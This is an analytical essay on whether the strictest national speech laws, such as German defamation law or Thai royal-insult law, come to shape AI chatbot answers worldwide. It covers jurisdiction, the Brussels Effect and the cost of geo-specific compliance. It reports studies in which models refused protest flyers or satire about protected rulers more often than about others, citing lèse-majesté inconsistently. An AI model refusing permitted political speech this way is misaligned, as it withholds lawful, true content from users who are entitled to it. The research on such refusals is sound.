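# How the strictest national speech laws may come to set the worldwide behavior of AI models

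## What it would take for one country's speech law to govern an AI model everywhere

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude run on large language models, programs that learn to answer questions and write by training on vast amounts of text. A small number of companies build the leading models and serve them to users across most of the world, but speech laws differ between countries. A sentence about a politician that is lawful in Chicago may bring a lawsuit in London, and a joke about a king that goes unnoticed in London may bring a prison sentence in Bangkok. If a company changes its model to satisfy one country, it may also change what people in every other country read. Some expect the strictest law to end up governing everyone in this way. Others expect each law to affect only the country that passed it, since companies can vary their products by country. Still others think that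 American law and the companies' own policies determine most of a model's output.

Suppose a chatbot tells a user that the mayor of a town in country A, who has never been charged with a crime, once went to prison for bribery. Lawyers in country A threaten to sue the chatbot's company, which has its headquarters elsewhere, for defamation. The company can change the answer only for users in country A, or for everyone, including users in country B, where the same suit might have failed. Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, threatened to sue OpenAI over a similar answer, as Reuters reported in *Australian mayor readies world's first defamation lawsuit over ChatGPT content* (2023).

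### What the mayor would have to prove

Defamation is a false statement of fact that damages someone's reputation. According to *Defamation*, a guide from the digital rights group EFF, American courts typically require the plaintiff to show that the defendant made a false and defamatory statement about them, was at least negligent, and published the statement to at least one other person without a legal privilege, such as the one that covers testimony in court. The plaintiff must also show financial loss, unless courts treat that kind of statement as harmful in itself. A chatbot's user counts as the other person, so a single answer may be enough for publication.

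The older common law, which the United States inherited from England, was much easier on plaintiffs. According to CALI's *Introduction to Defamation's Elements at Common Law (Until 1964)*, if a statement plainly identified and defamed the plaintiff, the plaintiff had to prove only that it was published without privilege and that it either caused financial loss or belonged to a category for which courts presumed damage. Courts also presumed that the statement was false, so the publisher had to prove it was true.

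That last presumption matters most when nobody can establish the facts. In *Philadelphia Newspapers, Inc. v. Hepps* (1986), a case about a newspaper that had linked a beer retailer to organized crime, the U.S. Supreme Court reasoned that the burden of proof decides the outcome when a statement can't be proved true or false. It required plaintiffs suing the media over matters of public concern to prove falsity, accepting that some false statements would go without a remedy because the opposite rule would lead to damages for some true ones. England kept that opposite rule. Under the UK Parliament's *Defamation Act 2013*, truth is a defense, but the defendant must show that the statement is substantially true.

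Germany is harder to classify. According to Grün and Prinz's *Germany Media Law Guide*, an applicant for an injunction or damages must prove that the statement is untrue. But section 186 of the German Criminal Code punishes a degrading factual claim about another person "unless this fact can be proven true" (translation from MTR Legal's *Legal Lexicon*). In a prosecution, at least, the speaker bears the risk that the claim cannot be proven.

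The countries differ more on fault. An American public official suing over official conduct must show "actual malice", meaning the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. In *Gertz v. Robert Welch, Inc.* (1974), the U.S. Supreme Court let states set a lower standard for private persons, as long as they required some fault. An English claimant does not have to prove fault. The defendant can argue that it reasonably believed publication was in the public interest, but it is hard to see who at an AI company would have held that belief about a sentence nobody there had read.

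Countries also differ in how they treat intermediaries, the services that carry other people's words. Section 230 of the U.S. Communications Decency Act bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. English and European law protect website operators and hosts on narrower terms. Whether these laws help an AI company depends on whose words a chatbot's answer is. A regional court in Munich, LG München I (2026), held that the AI summaries above Google's search results are Google's own content, a ruling that Google said it would appeal, according to *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers* (2026). The Federalist Society's *When AI Defames* (2025), a commentary by a law firm that was suing Meta at the time, likewise argues that AI output is the company's own words under both Section 230 and the English defense.

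| Setting | United States | England | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof of truth | Plaintiff proves falsity on matters of public concern | Defendant proves substantial truth | Applicant proves untruth, say Grün and Prinz; the Criminal Code puts the risk on the speaker |
| Fault | Actual malice for public officials and public figures; usually at least negligence for private persons | None to prove; reasonable belief in the public interest is a defense | None for an injunction; culpability counts toward compensation |
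| Damages | Actual injury; on public matters, presumed or punitive damages require actual malice | Available only if the statement caused or is likely to cause serious harm | Compensation for suffering only in grave cases, recently about €5,000 to €400,000 |
| Legal costs | Each side usually pays its own | Loser usually pays | Loser pays, on a statutory scale |
| Intermediaries | No treatment as publisher of others' content | Defense for website operators, with a complaint procedure | Host protection under EU law, which the Munich court denied to AI summaries |

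The mayor would probably do worst in the United States. England looks better for a plaintiff who wants money, although *New UK Defamation Act* (Wilkins, 2014) says the 2013 reform shifted the emphasis toward publishers. Germany suits a plaintiff who mainly wants the statement removed. Grün and Prinz say that courts there usually grant a preliminary injunction within two weeks of filing, without a jury or pre-trial disclosure of documents by the plaintiff. Such a quick order may matter more to an AI company than a damages award years later, because it forces an engineering decision while the model is in use.

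### Making a rule, hearing a case, enforcing the result

A country needs more than a plaintiff-friendly law to hold a company abroad to it. The American Society of International Law's *Jurisdictional, Preliminary, and Procedural Concerns* (2014), part of a handbook for judges, separates three powers of a state: to make its law apply to a person or an act, to bring someone before its courts, and to compel compliance or punish disobedience.

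The power to make rules extends furthest. International law recognizes this power over conduct that has a substantial effect inside a state's territory, according to the American Law Institute text reproduced in H2O's *Chua Han Mow v. United States*. The mayor lives and holds office in country A, so country A can plausibly apply its law to the answer even if the company's servers and engineers are all elsewhere.

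Courts differ more in which cases they will hear. The Munich judges heard their case because the publishers who complained were based in the city and people could read the statements there. An English court must decline a defamation case against a defendant from outside the United Kingdom unless England and Wales is clearly the most appropriate place to sue.

Enforcement, by contrast, is mostly territorial. The American Society of International Law gives the example of a valid American judgment against someone whose property is abroad. The United States may not seize that property itself. Country A can fine the company's local subsidiary, take money from its local accounts, or perhaps have local network operators block the service. To collect anything elsewhere, it needs help from another country's courts.

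The reach of country A's law depends heavily on what the company has to lose there. A company with nothing in country A can ignore the mayor's letter, but one with staff and revenue there will find an order hard to ignore, so the order's wording matters a great deal. In Munich, where each breach of the injunction can cost up to €250,000, Google asked the judges to confine any order to German territory. Even if no court orders a worldwide change, the company may make one because it is cheaper to fix the answer once for everyone (uniform compliance) than to maintain a separate version for one country's users (local compliance).

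### What kind of rule, and where in the product

The size of the saving depends on what the law demands. The mayor's claim concerns one statement, and the company can meet it by correcting that statement. A category ban covers a whole class of speech, such as Holocaust denial or insults to a monarch, so the company must work out in advance which of countless possible answers would break the law. Such bans are common on paper. *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026), from the Oversight Board, the independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions, cites a UNESCO count of 160 countries where defamation is still a crime, including under laws against insulting royalty or public authorities, though many of those countries do not actively enforce these laws.

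A duty to present the government's account of events goes even further than a ban on insulting the monarch, because a model cannot comply by refusing to discuss the subject. Semafor's *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi's G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version* describes a softer form of this demand. A person who worked on the project said the United Arab Emirates hopes its own version of ChatGPT will project a political line consistent with the monarchy's. This is a customer's wish, not a legal duty, and it concerns a separate product. The global ChatGPT would remain available in the country, with restrictions only where Emirati law prohibits the content.

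A company can act on any of these rules at four places:

- The weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how a model responds, are common to all users of that model, so a change to them travels everywhere.
- The system instructions, a text that the company puts before the user's message, can differ from one country to the next.
- An output filter, separate software that checks an answer and can block it before the user sees it, can apply one country's rules to that country's users alone.
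- The availability of the product is the bluntest tool, since the company can withdraw a feature or the whole service from a country.

One country's speech law could most easily affect other countries through a model's weights. The effect would extend beyond the company's own chatbot, because banks, software firms and governments build products on the same models, and the Oversight Board warns that they may find it difficult to override a restriction in the model itself. But a company can sometimes make the weights differ by country at acceptable cost. The Decoder's *OpenAI's UAE deal with G42 shows AI models are cultural products* reports that OpenAI is making the Emirati version by fine-tuning, which means further training an existing model, because training a new one would cost more.

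### When country A governs users in country B

Under the effective governance test, country A governs users in country B if A's law causes them to get a different answer that neither B's law nor the company's own preference would have produced. A company's wish to avoid being sued in country A does not count as its own preference, because that wish is how A's law influences the company. A change that starts in one country and spreads everywhere therefore does not by itself prove that the first country governs the rest.

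If the company corrects the mayor's entry only in country A, users in country B still read the false story, and country A governs only its own residents. A worldwide correction prompted by the letter from country A would change the answer in country B, but the test would probably still fail, because companies have their own reasons not to spread falsehoods. OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026), a statement on adapting ChatGPT to different countries, says that localization "cannot change the substance or balance of facts presented". A company that follows such a policy would correct a known error for everyone, whichever country the complaint came from. Country B's law might also encourage the correction. The Federalist Society commentary argues that in the United States, a company that keeps repeating a libel after a warning may be showing the reckless disregard that a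 public figure has to prove.

In a variation on this example, an old newspaper article reports that the mayor was convicted, but the court file has been lost and the mayor denies the conviction. The chatbot repeats the report and names the article as its source. Under country A's law, the company must prove the conviction and cannot, so it deletes the answer for all users. In country B, the suit would have failed because the mayor would have to prove both falsity and actual malice. Without the threat from country A, the company would have left the answer alone. The test is met because users in country B have lost an answer that may be true due to a foreign rule about the burden of proof. The judges in *Hepps* were concerned about this situation, but here the people harmed live outside the country that made the rule.

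The test is harder to apply to real companies because it depends on what a company would have done without the law, which outsiders rarely see. A company can present a legal concession as its own policy, or blame the law for a choice it preferred anyway. The timing of a change helps show whether the law caused it, as does comparing the answers users get in different countries.

### One correction or a more timid model

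The company can also protect itself from the mayor by correcting the one false answer. In the Munich case, later versions of Google's summary included a warning not to confuse the publisher with a dubious firm that appears in similar contexts. A cruder fix is a filter that cuts off any answer containing the person's name, as ChatGPT did for a time with Hood's. Or the company can train the model to refuse questions about anyone's crimes, or to answer them so vaguely that nobody could sue.

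Correcting a false sentence does users in country B no harm and probably helps them. General caution also deprives them of true answers, such as those about a surgeon with a record of malpractice or a minister under investigation, and they will never know that an answer was available. American courts have long worried about the same effect on newspapers. In a passage that *Hepps* repeats from an earlier case, the Supreme Court warned that critics may hold back true statements because they doubt they can prove them in court or fear the expense of trying. An AI company has even less reason to take the risk, because a newspaper depends on its stories for its business, while a chatbot's maker earns next to nothing from any one answer about a mayor and could lose a lawsuit over it. General caution is also tempting because correcting one answer does nothing to prevent the next false statement about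 somebody else.

The best evidence that models refuse more often to criticize authorities protected by speech laws comes from the Oversight Board. In March 2026 its researchers tested ten models from six companies with seven kinds of request about leaders and institutions. Five of the jurisdictions enforce laws against criticizing authority (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey), and five have no such laws or hardly enforce them (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States). The researchers sent the requests in English from an Australian internet address, so that no restrictive country's law covered the user. When asked for a protest flyer or a satirical limerick, the models refused 34% of requests about the countries that enforce such laws and 14% of requests about the others. Gemini 3 Pro, asked for a flyer against the King of Thailand, replied that it could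 not produce content that "violates lèse-majesté laws".

The study cannot show that Thai law is governing a user in Australia, although the result looks that way, and the Oversight Board says it does not know the cause. The models' explanations of their refusals are poor evidence, since some cited a general policy against criticizing named leaders and then wrote the flyer against Donald Trump. The pattern could come from the training text, from safety training that treats protest in a dictatorship as dangerous for the user, or from deliberate restriction. When the researchers asked for opinions instead of a flyer or poem, refusal rates did not differ significantly between the two groups.

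Earlier tests suggest that company policy accounts for a good part of how cautious models are. In early 2024, most of the chatbots examined by the think tank The Future of Free Speech refused more than 40% of its prompts, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Freedom of Expression in Generative AI*. The think tank's *That Violates My Policies* (2025) reported that some models had become more open by April 2025. A shift that fast is easier to explain by changes in company policy than in national law. Moreover, the Oversight Board's prompts concerned rulers and governments, the people whom category bans protect, so they provide little evidence of whether the threat of ordinary defamation suits has made models more guarded about a small-town mayor.

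## The case that the strictest law governs everyone

Four premises support the view that the strictest speech law ends up governing everyone. First, an AI company will not leave a valuable market to avoid its speech law. Second, that country can punish the company if it stays and ignores the law. Third, one version of a model for the whole world costs less than several. Fourth, a single version has to be lawful everywhere the company offers it, so it has to follow the strictest rule. If all four hold, a user in Chicago may get an answer that the company restricted to satisfy a court in Munich, even though no German court claimed authority over Chicago.

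The argument comes from the study of EU regulation. In *The Brussels Effect*, the law professor Anu Bradford (2012) gave that name to the spread of EU rules abroad through markets, and argued that no other jurisdiction had comparable power. She based the theory on rules such as those on chemicals, mergers and privacy. Whether it applies to a chatbot's answers depends on how well speech law meets the theory's conditions.

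### Bradford's five conditions

Bradford (2014), in *Exporting Standards*, starts with market size. A company adapts to a country's rules when the sales at stake there are worth more than the cost of adapting, so its decision depends on how much it sells there compared with elsewhere. EU rules on recyclable parts and toxic metals in cars affected Japanese and Korean manufacturers, which had a strong presence in Europe, but hardly affected American manufacturers, which sold almost no cars there.

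The country also needs regulatory capacity, meaning officials with the knowledge to write workable rules and the power to fine companies or shut them out of the market. It must also want strict rules, because Bradford concludes that "the more stringent regulator prevails." A lenient rule cannot spread this way, because a company that meets the strict rule usually meets the lenient one too.

The fourth condition is that the rules apply to something that cannot easily move away, which Bradford calls an inelastic target. A tax on financial trades may drive trading to another financial center, but European shoppers stay in Europe whatever the EU requires of their food. Speech laws fit this condition well. Even if an AI company moved every engineer out of country A, the mayor and the people reading about him would still be there.

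So far, the country controls only what companies sell to its own residents. For its rule to go further, the product must also be non-divisible, meaning that the company cannot reasonably keep different versions for different countries. The reason may be legal. When the EU blocked General Electric's $42 billion takeover of Honeywell in 2001, the deal failed everywhere, although American authorities had cleared it, because two companies cannot merge in one country and stay apart in another. The reason may also be technical, as when Google changed how it stored data worldwide because it had difficulty isolating its European data. Or it may be economic, as when Dow Chemical brought all its production into line with EU chemical rules, wherever it sold the product. In the interview *The European Union in a globalised world*, Bradford (2021) adds that the reason may be reputational, because some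 companies can't risk signaling to other customers that they look after Europeans better.

Many products are separable, however. Film distributors put region codes on DVDs to vary content and prices by region, and a multinational can follow European labor law in Europe without offering the same holidays elsewhere. An AI model is partly separable. Its weights resemble the chemical plant because a second set is expensive to produce and maintain, but an output filter is more like a region code.

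Bradford distinguishes two forms of the effect. In the de facto form, companies choose to apply the strict rule everywhere. In the de jure form, other governments adopt the rule as their own law. Sometimes they do so because companies that already comply lobby for it, so that their domestic rivals must bear the same costs. People often confuse the two forms. The spread of the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, into other countries' statutes is one of the best-known examples of the Brussels Effect, but Privacy Laws & Business' *EU AI Act* points out that it is de jure.

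The difference matters under the effective governance test. If country B copies country A's speech law, B's own law changes what its users read, and its legislature can repeal it. People in country B come under a law that none of their representatives passed only when a company chooses to extend A's rule to them. The case that the strictest law governs everyone therefore depends mainly on what companies choose to do.

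### The prediction for AI and how it has fared

Siegmann and Anderljung's *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* applied the theory to the EU's draft AI Act in August 2022, three months before ChatGPT was released. In their account, a company first decides whether the EU is still worth serving under the new rules. If it stays, it compares the profit it would earn outside the EU from the EU-compliant product, after the running costs of compliance, with the profit it would earn there from a different product, after the cost of developing and maintaining a second version. The one-time costs of compliance don't affect this comparison, because the company has already paid them to stay in the EU.

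The cost of a second version depends on how early in production the two versions must diverge. If a rule requires different training data, the company may have to train a second model. If it requires only a notice that the user is talking to a machine, a small change to the interface for European users is enough. Siegmann and Anderljung give the example of Tesla, which used a software update to restrict Autopilot's functions in Europe and left its cars elsewhere unchanged.

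They expected companies to choose to apply parts of the AI Act outside the EU, especially rules for products such as medical devices and perhaps for some general-purpose models, the kind that chatbots run on. They expected most prohibitions not to spread, because a company can keep a banned product out of the EU. They reached no firm conclusion on liability, since there was little evidence that EU liability rules had changed companies' behavior even inside the EU. They thought any changes that liability did cause would spread more readily when a company made them early in development or could extend them cheaply. Prohibitions are the closest equivalent in their report to a category ban, and liability is the closest to a defamation suit.

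Their report also mentions a speech precedent, the EU's code of conduct on illegal hate speech, which was voluntary but which large platforms including Google and Facebook applied worldwide. Siegmann and Anderljung suggest that this is easier in a market with few large companies, because if all of them adopt a rule, none loses customers to a more permissive rival. AI also has few leading companies. But the platforms had their own reasons to remove hate speech, so the episode is weak evidence that European law changed their behavior.

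Since 2025, some evidence has supported the prediction. The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models took effect that August, along with a code of practice that Chatham House's *The EU’s new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) describes as non-binding guidelines on areas including transparency, copyright and safety. OpenAI, Microsoft, Google, Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere and Mistral all signed it, according to TechTarget's *U.S. could feel effects of EU AI Act as companies comply*. But signing leaves the decisive choice open, because a company can write its safety report under the code for Europe alone or write one that regulators elsewhere could also accept, as Christoph (2026) explains in *The EU’s Real AI Leverage*.

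Euronews' *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules* (2026) covers a Thomson Reuters Foundation study of 2,973 companies. Of the companies that cited the AI Act in their disclosures, 47% had their headquarters outside the EU. The foundation called the effect visible and significant but "not yet broad-based". The 47% figure is limited evidence that the Act changes how companies behave outside Europe, since a Japanese company may cite it only because it sells in Europe and still treat its customers in Japan as before.

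The evidence of company choice is more direct for products in general. The Centre for European Policy's *Brussels Defect Instead of Brussels Effect* reports a survey in which more than two-thirds of companies applied EU product standards outside the EU. Yet 70% considered this a disadvantage, mainly because it raised costs and reduced flexibility. Companies that extend a rule reluctantly will probably stop once separate versions become cheap enough.

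Other observers think the effect is fading. The Centre for European Reform's *If the “Brussels effect” fades in tech markets* (2025) notes that technology companies increasingly withhold new services from Europeans and blame EU law. These companies are choosing to leave the market, at least for one product. Zuleeg's *The Death of the Brussels Effect* (2025) argues that Europe's declining economic weight had already weakened the effect and that American politics is now ending it. In *Brussels effect or experimentalism?* (2025), Crum considers it too early to judge the effect by its results, but expects governments to borrow selectively from one another instead of following a single rule-setter.

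Crum also observes that the AI Act is largely procedural. A company can document its training, assess its risks and report incidents without changing what its model says about a mayor. So even if the AI Act became the world standard, German defamation law or Thai royal insult law might not spread the same way. The argument that they would has to rely on how a single model copes with many speech laws at once.

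### What a model can say if it must be lawful everywhere

Suppose a company offers the same model in n countries. Let P_i be the set of outputs that the law of country i permits. A uniform product may say only what lies in every one of these sets, which mathematicians call their intersection:

P_1 ∩ P_2 ∩ … ∩ P_n

Adding a country can shrink the set of sentences that are legal in every country, but can never enlarge it. A liberal speech law in one country therefore can't offset a strict law in another. If the United States permits a sentence and Germany forbids it, a model that obeys both laws and behaves the same everywhere can't produce it for any user.

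A single country's law would determine the result only if it were the strictest on every subject, but real laws are strict about different things. One country protects its king, another bans Holocaust denial, and a third makes publishers prove that what they print is true. A model that satisfies all three is more restricted than any one of them requires. Bradford wrote in 2014 that companies unable to divide their markets may end up following stricter standards than any single regulator would have imposed. Users of such a model live under a combination of laws that no legislature has considered as a whole.

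Small national bans can add up to a large worldwide restriction. Suppose that each of 50 countries bans 3% of contentious outputs, such as claims about politicians, religion or disputed history, and that each country's choice is independent of the others'. A model that obeyed every ban everywhere could produce only about 22% of those outputs (0.97 to the 50th power).

Real bans overlap, so this calculation overstates the loss. Countries that forbid Holocaust denial forbid much the same sentences, and if all 50 banned the same 3%, 97% would survive. But laws against insulting a country's ruler hardly overlap, because each protects a different person. Nobody has measured the true figure, but it would lie between 22% and 97% if bans on the whole overlap more than they would by chance. Most chatbot requests, such as those for help with a recipe or a spreadsheet, aren't contentious anywhere and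 would be unaffected.

Regulators could easily miss a loss that builds up in this way. Almada and Radu (2024) argue in *The Brussels Side-Effect* that the AI Act borrows its method from product safety law, which measures a risk by multiplying the likelihood of a harm by its severity. That method deals poorly with practices that do little harm individually but a lot in combination. Almada and Radu still expect the Act to spread, and this weakness to spread with it. A missing answer about one mayor is a very small harm that a safety assessment would hardly register, even if the model had lost thousands of such answers.

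### When one answer for everyone is the cheapest

The set argument applies only if the company keeps one product, and it will do that only when the alternatives cost more. Suppose a company earns 50 million dollars a year in a country with a strict speech law and 900 million elsewhere, and treating that country's users separately would cost 5 million a year. The company can make the required change for everyone, make it only in the strict country, or leave that country.

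| Choice | Yearly result if separate treatment costs 5 million | Yearly result if it costs 60 million |
|---|---|---|
| Make the change for everyone | 950 million, minus revenue lost elsewhere | 950 million, minus revenue lost elsewhere |
| Make the change only in the strict country | 945 million | 890 million |
| Leave the strict country | 900 million | 900 million |

If separate treatment costs 5 million, changing the answer for everyone is the cheapest choice only if the company would lose less than 5 million in revenue elsewhere, or about 0.56% of 900 million. If it would lose more than that, the company does better to confine the change to the strict country. Leaving that country is never the best choice, because the company would give up 50 million to save 5 million.

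Now suppose separate treatment costs 60 million, perhaps because the rule requires a second set of weights. That is more than the company earns in the strict country, so it would do better to either change the answer for everyone or leave. The threshold rises to 50 million, or about 5.6% of revenue elsewhere. If a worldwide change would cost less than that, users everywhere get the strict country's answer. Otherwise, leaving is cheapest, and the strict country's residents lose the product.

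In both versions, the threshold is the cost of separate treatment or the revenue from the strict country, whichever is smaller, divided by revenue elsewhere. This qualifies Bradford's condition about market size. A country worth only 1 million a year to the company could still cause a worldwide change if the change cost less than 1 million elsewhere, or about 0.11% of revenue there. A small country is unlikely to force a costly change on the world, but many changes to a chatbot's answers cost very little.

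The example suggests that corrections nobody notices will go worldwide, while conspicuous bans will stay local. Few people outside country A ask about its mayor, so deleting a sentence about him everywhere loses no customers. A model that refused to joke about any monarch, or to discuss a famous massacre, would annoy users in every country, attract press coverage and help competitors. Siegmann and Anderljung's expectations about prohibitions and cheap changes support this prediction. So does Bradford's remark in the 2021 interview that some American technology companies had adopted the EU's stricter rules on online speech but, wanting their customers' trust, had not adopted China's, which are stricter still.

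If the prediction is right, the strictest law governs everyone only in matters that customers overlook. Open political censorship, which people probably fear most, would be the least likely to spread. The restrictions that do spread can still do harm, because companies respond to lost revenue, and users in country B who lose access to the old report of the mayor's conviction won't cancel their subscriptions over it. Plaintiff-friendly defamation law may therefore have a greater effect abroad than category bans, even though each lawsuit concerns only one person.

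The same reasoning applies to general caution, up to a point. A model that is slightly vaguer about everyone's crimes may stay below the threshold for years. But one that refuses every question about a politician's record will lose customers to a rival that answers.

### Few countries are copying the AI Act

Critics of the Brussels Effect often point out that other governments have shown little interest in the AI Act. After South Korea passed its own AI law in December 2024, a commentary from the think tank CEPA found that only Canada and Brazil were drafting similar frameworks, and both bills were stuck in the legislature. Peru had passed AI laws that resembled the EU's, but analysts doubted it could enforce them. The United Kingdom, Japan, Singapore, Australia, New Zealand and Switzerland had chosen lighter approaches.

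South Korea's law borrows the EU's vocabulary of risk and transparency, but it doesn't require developers to undergo an outside audit, and its highest fine is 30 million won, about €21,000, according to CEPA. The EU's AI Act allows fines of up to 7% of a company's worldwide turnover. For the company in the example, 7% would be $66.5 million, more than it earns in the strict country, while the Korean fine would be too small to affect its decision.

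This is good evidence against the de jure form of the effect for AI, but much weaker evidence against the de facto form, because a company can build one product to EU specifications whether or not Canada passes a bill. CEPA itself accepts that if a few large companies decide this is cheaper, businesses that build on their products will inherit the EU's requirements.

Speech law depends even less on imitation, since countries punished defamation and protected their rulers without following the EU's example. The objection does weaken the idea that there will be one strict standard for companies to adopt. If governments insist on their own approaches to AI, companies will face more rules that differ from one another, and some of those rules will eventually conflict.

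### When countries demand opposite things

If two countries require contradictory answers to the same question, a company cannot lawfully offer a model that answers it the same way in both. Suppose two neighbors claim the same island, and each requires chatbots to say the island belongs to it and forbids them to say it belongs to the other. Any answer breaks at least one of these laws, and so does a refusal to answer.

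Siegmann and Anderljung assume for simplicity that a product which complies with EU law also complies with every other country's law, though they acknowledge that incompatible foreign rules would undermine the Brussels effect. *AI regulation*, by Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold, starts from conflict between governments. In its account, companies respond to a new rule by complying, leaving, or moving the regulated activity to a more lenient country. If several governments extend their laws beyond their borders, companies may face overlapping and contradictory obligations that they can't escape by moving. For AI, it predicts fragmentation with occasional cooperation, because too much is at stake for governments to let a foreign power set the rules.

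Defenders of the strictest-law view can reasonably answer that most speech laws are prohibitions, and prohibitions cannot contradict one another, because a model that says nothing on a subject obeys all of them. Only a duty to speak creates a contradiction, and such duties are much rarer than bans. Defamation law, for instance, generally requires a company to stop saying something. A uniform model could therefore satisfy both the mayor's complaint and the laws against insulting monarchs, although it may have to avoid many subjects.

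This answer works for each law taken separately, but it leaves out how complying with one law changes the cost of complying with the next. A company that wants to serve both claimants to the island has to give their users different answers, so it must find out where users are and maintain instructions or filters for each country. Siegmann and Anderljung observe that companies which already vary a product between markets tend to keep doing so when a new rule arrives, because they have already paid much of the cost. The company can reuse the system it built for the island when another country bans insulting its king. Separate treatment might then cost much less than the 5 million dollars in the example, and a worldwide change would have to cost less than that lower amount to be worth making. A few contradictory duties could therefore keep many ordinary bans local, with only the cheapest changes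 spreading worldwide.

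## The case that each law stops at its own border

On the territorial view, companies will normally obey each country's speech law only within that country. The mayor's complaint would change what people read in country A but not in country B.

### Control through people and property

The best-known defense of this view is *Who Controls the Internet?* (2006) by the law professors Jack Goldsmith and Tim Wu. They were answering internet enthusiasts such as John Perry Barlow, who declared in 1996 that governments had no sovereignty in cyberspace. Kerr's review of the book, *Enforcing Law Online* (2007), quotes its main claim that "physical coercion by government" remains far more important than anyone expected. Even if a company has no property or staff in a country, the state can pressure local businesses that the company needs, such as search engines and credit card companies. A 1999 attempt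 to turn Sealand, an abandoned tower in the North Sea, into a haven for companies escaping regulation failed partly because nobody would cooperate with companies based there.

Goldsmith and Wu also thought the internet was acquiring borders, so that what people saw increasingly depended on where they were. Another review, Gannon's *The Middle Lane on the Information Superhighway*, quotes them on Chinese censorship: "Government controls need not be perfect to be effective."

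The book opens with Yahoo, whose auction site offered Nazi memorabilia to users in France, where selling such goods is illegal. Yahoo told a French court that it could not hide the auctions from French users without removing them for everyone. According to Gannon, the court ruled against Yahoo only after the plaintiffs had shown that software could detect where users were. Yahoo gave in because it had assets in France to lose, but it removed the auctions for everyone, including American users.

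The case therefore supports only half of the territorial view. France could reach an American company through its property in France, but the effect extended beyond France. Whether France governed American users under the effective governance test depends on why Yahoo removed the auctions. Kerr attributes the removal partly to the difficulty of blocking only French users, which would make it an effect of French law. Gannon calls it an act of good sense, which leaves open the possibility that Yahoo was glad to drop the auctions.

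Goldsmith had already discussed such side effects in *Against Cyberanarchy* (1998). He imagines a Seattle bookseller that sells digital copies of *Lady Chatterley's Lover* worldwide, including to a buyer in Singapore, where the novel counts as pornography in his example. Critics of national regulation feared that such a bookseller, unable to tell where its buyers were, might withdraw the book everywhere. Goldsmith replies that laws have effects abroad all the time. For example, the U.S. Supreme Court once applied American antitrust law to London reinsurers whose conduct was legal in England. Had an English court applied English law instead, American consumers would have felt the consequences. He also dismisses the belief that each event falls under the law of a single territory as a nineteenth-century idea.

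Goldsmith defends a state's right to regulate harm on its own soil, but he does not claim that the effects of its regulation end at the border. A state's power to enforce its laws limits their reach. In an example from *Against Cyberanarchy*, the island of Tobago passes a law for the whole world, but the law matters only as far as Tobago can enforce it.

The stronger claim, that users in country B notice nothing, also requires that the company can tell its users apart and finds it worthwhile to treat them differently. Zittrain, a law professor, wrote in 2003 that fitting online activity to national borders eases the conflict between laws but gives up much of what people had cherished about a global internet.

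### How a provider finds out where a user is

An AI company can locate its users with the same signals that a streaming service or an online shop uses. None of these signals costs much, and they fail in different ways.

| Signal | How the provider gets it | Cost | Typical errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network address | Looks up the user's connection in a database of countries | Very low; the user does nothing | VPNs; company networks that connect through another country |
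| Account | Asks for a country or phone number at sign-up | Low, though it puts some people off | False or outdated entries; nothing on people without an account |
| Payment | Reads the card's country or the billing address | Low; the payment company supplies it | Nothing on free users; cards from a former home or a foreign employer |
| Device | Asks for the GPS position, or reads the app store region, time zone and language | Low in money, higher in privacy | Users who refuse permission; a language setting that says little about location |

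Geo-blocking usually starts with the user's network address. According to Kerr, commercial services in the mid-2000s could identify a user's country with at best 99% accuracy, but they could not locate AOL subscribers, and determined users could evade them fairly easily. Today the easiest way to evade geo-blocking is a VPN, which routes a user's connection through a computer elsewhere.

A 1% error rate in locating users would apply one country's speech law to far too few people abroad to make it a worldwide rule. Suppose a chatbot has a billion users, 2 million of them in country A, and places 1% of all users in the wrong country, chosen at random from 200. About 20,000 people in country A would escape its restrictions, and about 50,000 people elsewhere, or one in 20,000 of the users outside country A, would be restricted by mistake.

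The 20,000 residents who escape may cause more trouble. Kerr argues that an internet law's success depends partly on how much compliance it needs to achieve its goals. A state that wants most residents not to see insults to its king can tolerate 20,000 exceptions. But if the state punishes the company for every resident who sees one, the company can fully protect itself only by removing the insults everywhere or leaving the country.

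*Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) suggests that AI systems could work out which law applies from live location data, information about the user or the business deploying the system, and legal agreements that specify a jurisdiction. Providers can combine these signals to reduce errors. The paper leaves open whether legislators, courts, developers or users should make the final decision.

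AI companies already vary some answers by location, though they don't all rely on the same signal. In October 2026, Chen and Koudas (*Location, Location, Generation*, 2026) tested small versions of ChatGPT and Gemini with web search, using the programming interface (API) that other companies' software uses to send requests. They asked 300 questions about topics such as plumbers, sales tax and robot vacuums, and collected 31,200 answers. In some requests they declared a city, and in others they changed only the network the request came from.

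ChatGPT responded to the declared city but not to the network's location, while Gemini responded to the network's country but not to declared coordinates. To separate the effect of location from chance, Chen and Koudas asked every question twice from each place and subtracted the overlap in sources between places from the overlap between identical requests from the same place. A result of 0 means that location made no difference. For questions about nearby services, Gemini scored 0.43 between countries and 0.00 between New York and Los Angeles. It scored 0.23 between countries even on questions where location should hardly matter, such as which robot vacuum is best.

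These differences concern sources and recommended businesses, and the companies' consumer apps may behave differently from the API. The study shows that the technical means to treat countries separately exist, but not that anyone uses them to apply defamation law.

### Changing the answer in one country

Once the provider knows the user's country, the easiest step is to state in the system instructions where the user is and what the model must avoid there, which an engineer can do in minutes. But the model has to interpret those instructions, so it may apply the rule unevenly, and a persistent user can sometimes get it to break the rule.

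Telling a model the user's country can also affect answers that have nothing to do with the law. In *Unintended Effects of Geographic Conditioning in Large Language Models*, Col and Chan (2026) gave five models 100 open-ended requests unrelated to geography and told them that the user was in one of 193 countries. At most 0.04% of answers mentioned the country being tested when no location was given, compared with 3.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 21.6% for Llama 3.1-8B when the system instructions named a country. When a user profile placed above the request gave the location as Kiribati, a request for a metaphor about time produced "Time is a tide in Kiribati." Some models also took the placeholder "Unknown" for a real place and wrote about the kingdom of Unknown.

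The wording of the test may explain part of this effect, because the system instructions also included one to avoid being generic. Stray place names do little harm, but if a country's name alone can change a metaphor, a warning about that country's royal family could also make the model cautious about history or tourism there.

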